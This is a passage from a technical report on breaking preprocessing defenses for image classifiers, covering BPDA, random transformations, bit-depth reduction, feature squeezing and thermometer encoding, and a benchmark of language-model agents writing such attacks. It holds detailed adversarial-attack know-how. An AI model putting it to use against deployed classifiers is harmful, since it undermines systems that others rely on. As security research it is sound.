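Making new random draws at every step of the attack matters. In 2018, Xie and colleagues proposed a defense that enlarges each image to a random size and pads it to 331 × 331 pixels at a random position, which works out to 12,528 combinations. They attacked it using a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had originally labeled correctly, and they dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. They sampled from the distribution instead and brought accuracy to 0.0%. Against another defense, which randomly switches off units inside the network, they found that ten draws per step were enough for a useful gradient.

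Randomness also complicates the check in step 3, because a single wrong answer might be due to chance. Athalye and colleagues therefore also used a stricter standard that counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. For the defense that switches off units, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 was 0% by the ordinary standard and just under 10% by the stricter one.

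### How much of this can software do by itself?

The attack is short once someone has chosen h, but they first have to get the defense running and find the step that breaks the gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do all this unaided. It contains 51 implementations of published defenses and another 24 from a self-study course, which had been rewritten to be easy to analyze. For each defense, an agent (a language model that can run code and read the results) received the code, a working forward pass and 1,000 images. The agent counted as breaking the defense if it brought accuracy below half of the accuracy on clean images.

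The agent worked in four stages. It had to turn the defense into a function from image to class probabilities, make that function differentiable, take a single gradient step to test whether the direction was any use, and extend this to a repeated attack such as PGD. The table gives the number of published defenses, out of 51, that passed each stage with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
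|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Useful single step | 6 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Repeated attack | 5 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Carlini and colleagues warn that success at the middle stages is partly a matter of judgment, because a gradient only counts if it is useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the most defenses at the first stage, often because the defense modified images in plain Python code that was hard to convert. It failed on nine more at the second stage, almost always because the defense had a non-differentiable component with no straightforward differentiable version.

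BPDA is designed for that situation, and in at least one case the agent wrote an attack that superficially resembled it. The attack kept the hard step on the forward pass and used a custom gradient on the backward pass, but that gradient was the sum of the input pixels. No h that resembles the defense has such a gradient, and the attack failed. The agent never found a fix for cases where a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

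Lack of information doesn't seem to explain these failures. Other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defenses, and giving the model the relevant paper didn't significantly raise its success rate. The style of the code made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the published defenses, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, another neural-network library.

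Even a perfect agent might not reach 51, because the collection includes networks trained on adversarial examples, and some of these may keep more than half of their clean accuracy under any attack. On TRADES, one such method, the best agent reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 57.2%.

The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reported higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the published defenses, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably break more.

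## Why does the identity work when the true derivative is zero?

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity backward pass on the grounds that g(x) is close to x, but functions with similar values can have very different slopes. For example, x + 0.01·sin(200x) is always within 0.01 of x, yet its slope ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative a third of the time. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) calls BPDA a heuristic, which fairly describes the argument as it stands.

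The condition g(x) ≈ x limits the average slope of g over a distance. Suppose g never changes a pixel by more than η. If the attacker moves the pixel by t, the output also moves by t, to within 2η, so the average slope is within 2η/t of 1. For rounding, 2η is the quantization step Δ. With 256 levels and a move of 8/255, the average slope is within 1/8 of 1. The slope is zero at almost every point along the way, so the change in output comes from the eight jumps the pixel crosses.

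With eight levels, Δ is 1/7, more than four times a budget of 8/255, so the limit doesn't predict how a single pixel responds. The pixel may not change at all, or it may jump 4.6 times too far. An argument for coarse rounding therefore has to average over many pixels. The argument below is a reconstruction. Published work supports several of its steps, but the arithmetic for attacks is original to this report.

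### The average slope of a rounding step

Call the range of inputs that g rounds to one level a bin. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, and the attacker raises it by δ, which is less than Δ. The pixel crosses a jump only if it started within δ of the top of the bin, which has probability δ/Δ. If it crosses, the output rises by Δ. Otherwise the output stays the same. So

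mean change = Δ · (δ/Δ) = δ

variance = Δ² · (δ/Δ) · (1 − δ/Δ) = δ(Δ − δ)

With eight levels and δ = 8/255, 22% of such pixels jump by 0.143 and the other 78% don't change. The average rise is 0.031, the same as without rounding.

We get the same result by holding the pixel still and adding noise. Let u be uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and let x lie a fraction q of the way from one level to the next. *Nested Dithered Quantization for Communication Reduction in Distributed Training* (2019) contains a short proof that x + u rounds up with probability q and down with probability 1 − q. The average is the lower level plus qΔ, which is x itself:

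E[g(x + u)] = x

The derivative of the left side is exactly 1. In other words, rounding averaged over noise one bin wide is the identity.

Numerical analysts call the same randomization stochastic rounding. Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, date the idea to the 1950s and value it partly because it prevents stagnation, in which ordinary rounding discards each of a long series of tiny updates to a large number. PGD stalls at a rounding step for a similar reason.

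A deterministic defense adds no noise, however, so the even spread within bins has to come from the image. *GDNSQ* (2025), a paper on training low-precision networks, gives the usual condition: rounding error is roughly uniform if the signal is "busy" enough, though it is generally still correlated with the signal. A photograph with many shades is busy in this sense, unlike a scanned page of black text on white paper.

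### Thousands of pixels at once

For a single pixel, a 22% chance of a large jump is a poor substitute for a reliable small change. But an attack moves every pixel, and the jumps average out. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the rounded pixels, with d weights that all have the same size w but may differ in sign. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score. If the pixels' positions within their bins are independent, the score falls by dwε on average, with a standard deviation of w·√(dε(Δ − ε)). Dividing the second by the first gives

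relative scatter = √((Δ − ε)/ε) / √d

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d = 3,072. With Δ = 1/7 and ε = 8/255, the scatter is 1.89/55.4, or about 3.4%. Rounding to eight levels would change the attack's effect on the score by a few percent, and would be as likely to increase it as reduce it.

Real weights aren't equal, which raises the scatter. The general formula replaces √d with Σ|wᵢ|/√(Σwᵢ²). With weights drawn from a bell curve, the scatter is 4.3%, but if only 30 pixels determine the score, it is 34%. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar shades, so they often cross a jump together. If the image were made of flat patches of 16 equal values, and the weights within each patch were equal too, the scatter would be four times as large, at about 14%.

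An attacker can usually succeed despite a shortfall of this size. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an attack with a budget of only 2/255 reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 4.2%. At 8/255, the attack could lose a third of its effect and still be more than strong enough.

### A useful direction is enough

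An attack doesn't need the exact gradient. A small step raises a smooth loss whenever the step has a positive inner product with the gradient, meaning that the pixels that move the right way raise the loss more than the others lower it. PGD discards the size of each derivative and keeps only its sign. If all the derivatives were equally large and 70% of the signs were right, a step would still raise the loss 40% as much as one with every sign right.

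Some attackers choose not to use an exact gradient. *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence* (2021) analyzes a method that leaves the forward pass unchanged but drops the ReLU derivatives on the backward pass, although they are easy to compute.

With rounding, the signs are especially reliable because raising a pixel either raises its rounded value or leaves it unchanged. If the score is a weighted sum of the rounded pixels, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the identity has the largest effect possible within the budget, even though the true derivative is zero.

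The identity can also get the size of the effect wrong, because a neural network isn't a weighted sum. In the earlier one-pixel example, x = 0.485 lies between the levels 3/7, where the loss is 0.21, and 4/7, where it is 1.64. If we add noise one bin wide before rounding, the slope of the average loss is (1.64 − 0.21)/(1/7), or about 10. The identity gives 3.9, the slope at 3/7. *On Uniform Scalar Quantization for Learned Image Compression* (2023) lists the straight-through estimator as biased and the gradient of the average loss as a separate method. The bias makes no difference to PGD here, because both slopes are positive.

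This argument holds on average and may fail for a particular image. The exact forward pass helps correct for this. If the crossings so far have moved the input of f into a region where another direction works better, the next gradient reflects that and the next step can follow it.

### The estimator as a derivative under noise

Researchers who train quantized networks give similar explanations. In *Additive Noise Annealing and Approximation Properties of Quantized Neural Networks*, Spallanzani, Cavigelli and colleagues (2019) prove that averaging a step function over noise is a convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. If the noise density is smooth enough, the averaged function has a bounded, continuous derivative.

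They then apply this kind of averaging to the sign function with noise uniform between −1 and 1. The average of sign(x + noise) is x inside that interval, so its derivative is 1 inside and 0 outside. The clipped straight-through estimator for binary activations uses this derivative. In their interpretation, the estimator applies no noise on the forward pass and uniform noise on the backward pass.

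Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also tested whether the two passes should share the same noise. In one version, both passes shared noise that shrank to zero during training, layer by layer. Once it was gone from a layer, gradients could no longer pass through that layer to the ones below. In another version, the forward noise also shrank to zero, but the backward noise stayed constant. This network could keep learning after its forward pass had become exact, and it did better than the first. BPDA likewise combines an exact forward pass with a smoothed backward pass.

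This explains the derivative of a single hard step, but an attack needs the derivative of the loss through the whole classifier. Spallanzani and colleagues point out that averaging and composing functions don't generally commute. The average loss over noisy images differs from the loss at the average image unless the loss is linear.

*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Yanush and Flach, 2020) derives the straight-through estimator for networks of any depth whose binary units are random. The derivation first replaces the effect of flipping one unit with a linear approximation, which is sensible if many units feed into the next layer and each contributes little. Further linearizations then give the straight-through estimator. A similar condition applies to attacks on images, where thousands of pixels each contribute a little to the score.

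*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi, 2025) gives conditions under which the estimator is unbiased. Among other conditions, each unit's probability of switching on must depend linearly on the units before it, and the loss must be linear in the outputs. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, and the bias compounds from layer to layer. An attack on a rounding preprocessor avoids the compounding but still has the error from a nonlinear loss.

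These last two papers, like the 2013 experiments of Bengio and colleagues, concern units that are random by design, which makes the average loss smooth. They support using the identity against deterministic rounding only if the spread of pixel values can smooth the average loss as that randomness does.

### Handwritten digits and photographs

MNIST lacks that spread because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Chen and colleagues used this contrast to study why rounding seems to protect digits but not photographs. Their preprocessors replace each pixel with the nearest of k fixed values, called codewords. For the backward pass, the researchers used a smooth surrogate, an average of the codewords weighted toward the nearer ones. When g rounds each color channel separately, this surrogate always rises with the pixel value, so PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient, would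 take the same steps with the identity.

The table shows results for evenly spaced levels and classifiers with ordinary training. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives robust accuracy without rounding.

| Images | Budget | Levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 2 | 98.76 | 75.39 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 2 | 77.18 | 38.07 | 0.00 |
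| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 38.30 | 18.05 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8 | 83.66 | 9.12 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 32 | 94.40 | 4.51 | 4.20 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 8/255 | 8 | 95.06 | 18.28 | 7.83 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 1/255 | 8 | 88.10 | 30.80 | 27.50 |

The ImageNet row comes from an attack with a single step, so its robust accuracies are probably too high.

Rounding MNIST pixels to two levels creates a single jump, at 0.5. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross it. Chen and colleagues found that only about 47 of the 784 pixels (6%) in the median MNIST image could change level, compared with 60% if shades were spread evenly. Rounding removes any perturbation to the other pixels.

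For pixels that the attacker can't move across a rounding threshold, the identity's derivative of 1 is wrong even as an average over the attacker's whole range. But this error can't be what makes the attack fail, because no other method could move those pixels across a threshold either. Besides masking the gradient, rounding has limited how the attacker can change the input of f, as its designers intended.

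Unlike MNIST, CIFAR-10 has no clear color clusters. Its training images contain about 4 million distinct colors, and the most crowded color has over 1.5 million pixels within 8/255 of it. Even with 300 codewords chosen to suit the data, an attacker could turn the median image into about 300²⁷⁶ different discretized images, compared with 2⁴⁷ for MNIST. Chen and colleagues argue that at least one of these images probably fools f, because an ordinary classifier has misclassified points very close to almost every input. This argument is plausible, but neither it nor the large count proves that such an image exists.

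They explain the tradeoff with single-pixel images. The brightness scale is divided into m narrow intervals whose labels alternate between two classes. With far fewer than m codewords, images from both classes share a codeword, so no classifier can tell them apart. With about m codewords, accuracy is possible, but the codewords are so close together that a small perturbation changes one into another. In the CIFAR-10 rows of the table, two levels likewise ruin clean accuracy, while 32 levels preserve it but provide almost no protection.

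Choosing codewords to fit the data didn't help much on photographs. One method repeatedly picked the most common pixel value and discarded the values near it, and another used k-medoids, a standard clustering algorithm. With 300 codewords on CIFAR-10, the first method had 91.30% clean accuracy but 7.60% robust accuracy, and k-medoids had 92.73% clean accuracy but 8.56% robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, however, clustering raised robust accuracy from 38.07% to 48.44%.

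Chen and colleagues also prove that discretization works when pixels form well-separated clusters. In their idealized model, every pixel is one of a few true values plus a little noise, and each true value can be estimated from the training data to within ν. If the true values are more than 16ν apart, a perturbation of up to 5ν can't change any pixel's codeword. The discretized image then differs from the noise-free one by at most ν per pixel, so a classifier that tolerates errors of ν becomes robust to perturbations of up to 5ν.

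Finally, they computed certificates for MNIST, using two codewords. For each test image, they listed every discretized image the attacker could reach and ran the classifier on all of them. If it labeled them all correctly, no attack within the budget could succeed. This certified 96.43% of images at a budget of 0.1, compared with 94.18% for the best earlier method they cite. At a budget of 0.3, it certified only 4.31%.

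The drop mostly reflects how much computation the certificate requires. At a budget of 0.3, 95.67% of images had too many reachable versions to list, and Chen and colleagues found a wrong label for only 0.02%. Their gradient attack at the same budget left an adversarially trained classifier with 97.24% accuracy. The certificate gives a lower limit and the attack an upper one, so the true robust accuracy of such a defense could be anywhere from about 4% to 97%. A better attack on MNIST could therefore reduce accuracy much further at large budgets.

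### Classifiers that curve between levels

The averaging argument also weakens if the loss bends sharply over a single jump. When one pixel jumps up by Δ, the loss changes by roughly

Δ · L′ + ½ · Δ² · L″

where L′ and L″ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that pixel. The identity accounts only for L′. If L″ has the opposite sign and is larger than 2L′/Δ, the jump lowers the loss although the slope was positive. The earlier example of a gate with loss (b − 0.4)² has this problem in reverse.

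This error doesn't necessarily cancel out over many pixels. For a pixel placed at random in its bin, the average squared change after a shift of δ is δΔ, compared with δ² without rounding. With eight levels and a budget of 8/255, the effect of curvature along individual pixels is therefore 4.6 times as large as without the defense. With 16 levels, the factor is about 2. So the identity is least reliable when the rounding is coarse and the classifier is strongly curved.

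Retraining f on rounded images could make the attack less effective. The classifier then never receives values between the levels, so the training loss depends only on its outputs at the levels and does not directly constrain its slope there. When Chen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with eight levels, its robust accuracy at 2/255 rose from 9.12% to 28.13%. With two levels, it rose from 18.05% to 46.44%. The attack may have failed more often because the classifier became harder to fool or because its gradient became less useful. A transfer attack would be one way to tell these explanations apart.

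Rounding added much less to a classifier with adversarial training, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 46.80% with eight levels and 45.50% without rounding.

### Preprocessors that are close in value but respond differently

The limit of 2η/t holds only if g stays within η of its input for every image the attacker can reach, not just clean ones. A denoiser that removes a perturbation of size ε changes the perturbed image by about ε. With η and t both equal to ε, the average slope could be anywhere between −1 and 3.

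Suppose g replaces two neighboring pixels with their average. In a smooth part of an image, neighbors are almost equal, so g barely changes them. Suppose also that the loss rises at a rate of 3 with g's first output and falls at a rate of 2 with its second. With the identity as the backward pass, PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, so their average and the loss stay the same. The true derivative is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 for each pixel, so raising both would increase the loss.

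Even a thousand such pairs wouldn't make the attack work. Every pair has the same error, so the errors don't cancel as the partly random errors for different pixels do with rounding. The step has an inner product of zero with the true gradient, and repeating it doesn't help because g completely removes each new change.

In this example, the attacker can simply differentiate the average exactly. This is harder for diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) notes that exact gradients through the model take a lot of time and memory, so the usual BPDA attack treats purification as the identity and ignores its effect on the gradient. JPEG and learned compression can cause the same difficulty, since both may discard some patterns of change almost entirely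 while leaving the picture looking the same. If an identity attack on such a preprocessor fails, the attacker can't tell from that failure alone whether the defended classifier is robust or h was a poor choice.

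## How are bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding attacked?

Bit-depth reduction moves each pixel to a nearby level and returns an image of the same shape, so an attacker can use the identity as h. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a list of binary digits, which changes the shape, so the attacker has to build an h whose output has the new shape.

### Bit-depth reduction and feature squeezing

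A pixel stored in b bits can take 2ᵇ values. To reduce a pixel x between 0 and 1 to b bits, the preprocessor computes

g(x) = round((2ᵇ − 1) · x) / (2ᵇ − 1)

This is the rounding step of the earlier examples, with Δ = 1/(2ᵇ − 1).

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi) proposed this defense mainly as a way to detect attacks. The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on a reduced ("squeezed") copy. An ordinary image should get about the same class probabilities both times, so the detector rejects any image whose probabilities differ by more than a set threshold.

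Feature squeezing combines bit-depth reduction with spatial smoothing, which blends each pixel with its neighbors. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) explains that reducing bit depth removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Against attackers who did not account for the defense, the detector was right 99.74% of the time on a test set that was half ordinary and half adversarial. Squeezing alone restored the correct label for 84% to 100% of the adversarial examples.

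Xu and colleagues claimed robustness only against attackers who do not account for the defense. He and colleagues then took the defense into account and built adversarial examples that the classifier labels the same way with and without squeezing, which keeps the difference between the two predictions below the detection threshold. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past the detector with stronger settings of existing attacks, and the changes to the images were still hard to see. A larger perturbation pushes more pixels across a rounding boundary, even if the attacker does not model the rounding.

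### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested 3-bit reduction and JPEG compression as baselines on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They put more hope in three random transformations:

- Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Total variation minimization drops a random half of the pixels. It then looks for an image that fits the remaining pixels but has little total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. An adversarial perturbation adds fine variation, so the simplest image that fits should leave it out.
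- Quilting rebuilds the image from 5 × 5 patches. For each patch of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million clean ones and picks one at random.

Some of these defenses have drawbacks even without an attacker. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), total variation minimization has to solve an optimization problem for every input, and quilting lowers accuracy on clean images. Retraining the classifier on transformed images recovers much of the lost accuracy.

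Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained classifiers with four standard methods. Their attacker knew the weights of f but not the transformation, a setting they call gray-box. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and includes, for comparison, ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several models.

| Attack | Quilting | Total variation | Cropping | Ensemble adversarial training |
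|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.66 | 66.29 | 65.41 | 80.3 |
| One gradient step | 39.55 | 31.37 | 49.52 | 69.15 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 33.22 | 40.99 | 43.89 | 5.07 |
| DeepFool | 34.54 | 44.69 | 44.92 | 1.84 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30.51 | 48.41 | 41.06 | 22.23 |

The comparison favors the transformations because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network, which has no preprocessor, but only part of the other three defenses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also found that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak in this test, so an attacker could often defeat the rounding while ignoring it.

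From these results they concluded that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable. They expected a median filter to fail, because an attacker can differentiate through it. They thought quilting was safer because it makes a discrete choice among patches, then cuts and joins them along the best seams, which makes a differentiable approximation hard to build.

But BPDA with the identity needs only the output of the quilting code, not an imitation of the code. The attacker's pixels still determine which clean patches quilting selects, even though, as Guo and colleagues argued, the quilted image contains no pixels that the attacker has changed. Similarly, rounding returns only legitimate brightness levels, but the attacker chooses among them.

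Athalye and colleagues broke each of the five defenses separately, using the combinations of BPDA and EOT already listed. They tested 1,000 random images on a different classifier, InceptionV3, where the defenses had performed about as well as in the original paper. For each image, they tried to make the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. At the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues considered, the strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time at that size and reduced accuracy to 0%.

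The defenders cautioned Athalye and colleagues that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. That guarantee is weaker than a white-box one and depends on keeping the patches and the procedure secret.

### How large was the perturbation?

The break paper gives two sizes for this attack. Its text has a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel, and its table of results has 0.005. The two can't both be right, and the definition that Guo and colleagues use settles the matter. They measure a perturbation by its length relative to the length of the image:

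‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

The attack had a value of 0.01 on this measure. If an image has d pixel values, dividing both lengths by √d turns them into root-mean-square values, so

root-mean-square change = 0.01 × root-mean-square brightness

Brightness is never above 1, so the change can't exceed 0.01, which rules out 0.05. An image with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5 gives a change of 0.005. The table is therefore right, and the figure in the text is ten times too large.

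This makes the attack on bit-depth reduction more impressive, because 0.005 is about a twenty-ninth of the gap between two of the eight levels. If the attacker moves every pixel value by 0.005 and the shades are spread evenly, only 3.5% of the values cross a jump. But InceptionV3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 values, so about 9,400 of them jump by 0.143. With equal weights and independent positions, the relative scatter is about 1%, compared with 3.4% for the smaller CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255.

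However, rounding to eight levels multiplies the effect of curvature along individual pixels by Δ/δ, which is about 29 here, up from 4.6 in the CIFAR-10 example. The averaging argument therefore doesn't guarantee success at such small perturbations, so the published result matters more than the arithmetic.

### A code in place of a brightness value

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) aims to put a very nonlinear step between the image and the network, because trained networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. In a linear score, small changes add up. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 in the harmful direction, the score changes by about 95 times the typical size of a weight.

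Ordinary rounding doesn't do this well. The network still multiplies the rounded brightness by a single weight, so a perturbation wider than the gap between levels has a roughly linear effect. Buckman and colleagues instead replace each brightness value with l binary digits. In the notation of the break paper, digit k is

gₖ(x) = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so its code is 1111110000. The original paper prints the complement, 0000001111, but this doesn't change what the network can learn.

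The first layer of the network has a separate weight for every digit, so a pixel with brightness 0.61 contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆ to a unit in that layer. Raising the brightness from 0.59 to 0.61 switches on digit 6 and changes the contribution by w₆. Training can make each weight large or small, positive or negative, so the network can learn any staircase function of brightness, including one that is flat around the most common shades.

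Buckman and colleagues also tried one-hot codes, in which a single digit marks the level. Any two different one-hot codes are equally far apart, so the network has to learn that 0.6 is closer to 0.7 than to 0.1. Thermometer codes keep this information because closer levels differ in fewer digits.

The main experiments used 16 levels, so neighboring thresholds are 0.0625 apart. A budget of 0.031 lets an attacker move each pixel value within a window 0.062 wide. If pixel values are evenly spread, the attacker can change exactly one digit of the encoding for about 93% of them and none for the rest. This leaves many ways to change the input to f, but the attacker still needs a way to search through them.

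### The defenders' own attack

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD would stall, so they designed two white-box attacks for discrete codes. For each pixel, discrete gradient ascent uses the gradient of f to estimate which level within the perturbation budget would raise the loss most. It then switches the pixel to that level and repeats with a new gradient.

The other attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), makes the choice of level gradual. For each pixel, it gives every allowed level a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and feeds the network the average of the levels' codes, weighted by these shares. For example, if a pixel could take the code 1111110000 or 1111111000, with shares of 70% and 30%, the network would receive 0.3 as the seventh digit. The attack adjusts the shares by gradient ascent on the loss, then picks the level with the largest share for each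 pixel.

They found LS-PGA stronger and used it for all their results, with seven steps on CIFAR-10. Unlike BPDA, during its search LS-PGA gives the network blends that the real encoder never produces. It raises the loss on these blends, but the loss may fall when the attack finally rounds the shares.

The attack's settings may have weakened it further. The attack derives the shares from numbers that start as random draws with a standard deviation of 1. According to the workshop version of the paper, each step adds 0.01 times the gradient. Unless the gradients are large, seven such steps would hardly change the starting numbers, so the attack would choose levels almost at random.

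In their results, the one-step attack was slightly stronger than the seven-step attack. Athalye and colleagues list this among the symptoms of masked gradients, since an iterative attack should do better than a single step. On a thermometer network with ordinary training, the seven-step attack left 50.50% accuracy and the one-step attack left 48.50%. With one-hot codes, the figures were 53.11% and 52.07%.

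### The surrogate

Since the identity can't combine the derivatives for a pixel's digits into one, Athalye and colleagues use a clipped linear function for each digit:

hₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

This function is zero until x passes the threshold k/l, and then rises with a slope of 1. They justify it by claiming that rounding hₖ(x) down gives the true digit, but as printed this is wrong. Rounding down would turn every digit into 0, because hₖ(x) is always below 1. For example, with x = 0.66, k = 3 and l = 10, hₖ(x) = 0.66 − 0.3 = 0.36, which rounds down to 0, while the third digit of the code is 1. Rounding up gives the correct code, since hₖ(x) is positive exactly when x is above the threshold.

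The slip doesn't invalidate the attack as described, because BPDA uses only the slope of h and doesn't need to recover the digits from it.

The slope is more interesting. It is 1 if the pixel is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, so the slopes of the ten functions are the digits of the thermometer code. If vₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to digit k, the gradient that reaches the pixel is

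u = g₁(x)·v₁ + g₂(x)·v₂ + … + gₗ(x)·vₗ

At x = 0.66, the pixel's derivative is v₁ + v₂ + … + v₆, because only the digits that are on, six of the ten, pass their derivatives to the pixel.

The attacker needs to know how the loss changes when a single digit flips, and u is an imperfect measure of that. If the pixel rises past 0.7, only digit 7 changes, and u doesn't include v₇. If it falls to 0.6, only digit 6 changes, but u also includes v₁ to v₅, which are irrelevant to the move. Suppose v₁ to v₅ add up to 0.6, v₆ is −0.3 and v₇ is −0.2. Then u is 0.3 and PGD raises the pixel, although switching on digit 7 would lower the loss by about 0.2. Lowering the pixel would have switched off digit 6 and raised the loss by about 0.3.

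With 16 levels, a very dark pixel (below 0.0625) has a code of all zeros, so u is zero and PGD can't move the pixel unless a random start has already raised it above the first threshold.

The surrogate gives the right direction if the derivatives for a pixel mostly have the same sign. This is plausible for a network with ordinary training, where brightening a pixel tends to have a consistent effect. It is less certain after adversarial training, which can favor an irregular response, with some steps up and others down as the pixel brightens. A ramp of width 1/l centered on each threshold would be a closer match. This ramp is the digit averaged over noise one level wide, and it would pass on only the derivative for the nearest threshold, which the pixel is most likely to cross.

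### What the attack found

Athalye and colleagues first repeated the original evaluation, as they describe in their conference talk. Against LS-PGA with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the thermometer network was 50% accurate with ordinary training and 80% accurate with adversarial training. These figures match the published 50.50% and 79.16%, so a poor copy of the defense can't explain the results that followed.

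BPDA reduced the accuracy of the network with ordinary training from 50% to 0%. Despite any flaws, the surrogate was good enough for the attack to find an adversarial example for essentially every image, and the thermometer encoding had added no robustness of its own.

With adversarial training, the accuracy of thermometer encoding under attack fell from 80% to 30%, according to the July 2018 version of Athalye and colleagues' paper. Another version gives 20%. Both figures are well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which takes ordinary pixels, so adding thermometer encoding and its custom attack to adversarial training made the result worse.

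*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) also attacks thermometer encoding, without using the encoder's gradient. It trains substitute networks to imitate the defended classifier and uses them to build adversarial examples. It used four substitutes against a thermometer network for CIFAR-10.

The original paper already contained transfer results that should have raised doubts. Buckman and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary network with adversarial training and tried them on thermometer networks, also adversarially trained, with different numbers of levels. The table compares the accuracy these examples left with the accuracy under the white-box attack:

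| Network | Clean images | White-box attack | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3 | 50.00 | 67.00 |
| 4 levels | 84.47 | 61.88 | 72.96 |
| 8 levels | 85.17 | 67.23 | 71.11 |
| 16 levels | 89.88 | 79.16 | 67.96 |
| 32 levels | 90.30 | 72.91 | 59.32 |
| 64 levels | 89.95 | 69.37 | 51.82 |

The white-box attack does more damage than the transferred examples with ordinary pixels and with four or eight levels, as a white-box attack should. With 16 or more levels, the transferred examples do more damage.

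The transferred examples alone show that the 16-level network was at most about 68% robust, not 79%. With 64 levels, the limit was 51.82%, hardly better than the 50% for ordinary pixels under white-box attack. The true figures could be much lower, as BPDA showed, because the transferred examples came from a network without thermometer encoding and weren't designed to exploit it.

### Training against a weak attack

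Adversarial training tries to solve two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In practice, an attack approximates the solution to the inner problem. If the attack finds only mild perturbations, training lowers the loss on those but does not limit the loss on the worst allowed perturbation.

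The network can then lower its training loss either by becoming harder to fool or by changing so that the attack finds weaker examples. Thermometer codes make the second easier, because the separate weights for each digit let the network respond to blended codes differently from real ones. Both changes raise accuracy under LS-PGA, so testing with LS-PGA can't distinguish them. Athalye and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak training attack, because the network had never learned to resist anything stronger.

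Buckman and colleagues warn in their introduction that adversarial training tends to overfit to the attack it uses, and that networks trained against single-step attacks usually fail against stronger ones. They saw a related effect on handwritten digits, where their discretized networks resisted perturbations up to the size used in training. Beyond that size, accuracy collapsed immediately, while networks with ordinary pixels lost accuracy more gradually. They attributed this to the same nonlinearity that made the codes attractive.

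The two networks were trained against attacks of different quality, so the comparison between 30% and 47% doesn't prove that thermometer codes make a network less robust. PGD on ordinary pixels follows the true gradient, while LS-PGA searches through blends of thermometer codes. A fair test would train the thermometer network on examples from BPDA and then attack it with a fresh search. This would take more computation if BPDA needed more steps to find good examples, and the network might learn to exploit flaws in the surrogate, such as its zero gradient for dark pixels.

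## How is JPEG compression attacked?

JPEG compression also rounds values, but these are the strengths of wave patterns rather than the brightness of single pixels. Guo and colleagues tested a defense that compresses and decompresses each image before passing it to the classifier. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Adversarial perturbations often look like fine, random dots, so defenders hoped compression would remove them.

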